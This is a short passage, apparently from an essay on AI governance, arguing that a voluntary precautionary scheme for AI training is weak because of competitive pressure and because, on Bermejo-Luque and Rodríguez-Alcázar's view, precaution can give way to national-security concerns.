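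No law requires companies to use this scheme, and a company that adopted it voluntarily might fall behind competitors that did not. Even if a government made the scheme law, Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar would let the duty of precaution give way when it conflicts with another political requirement. A government that feared losing its lead to China could invoke national security and let the training continue.
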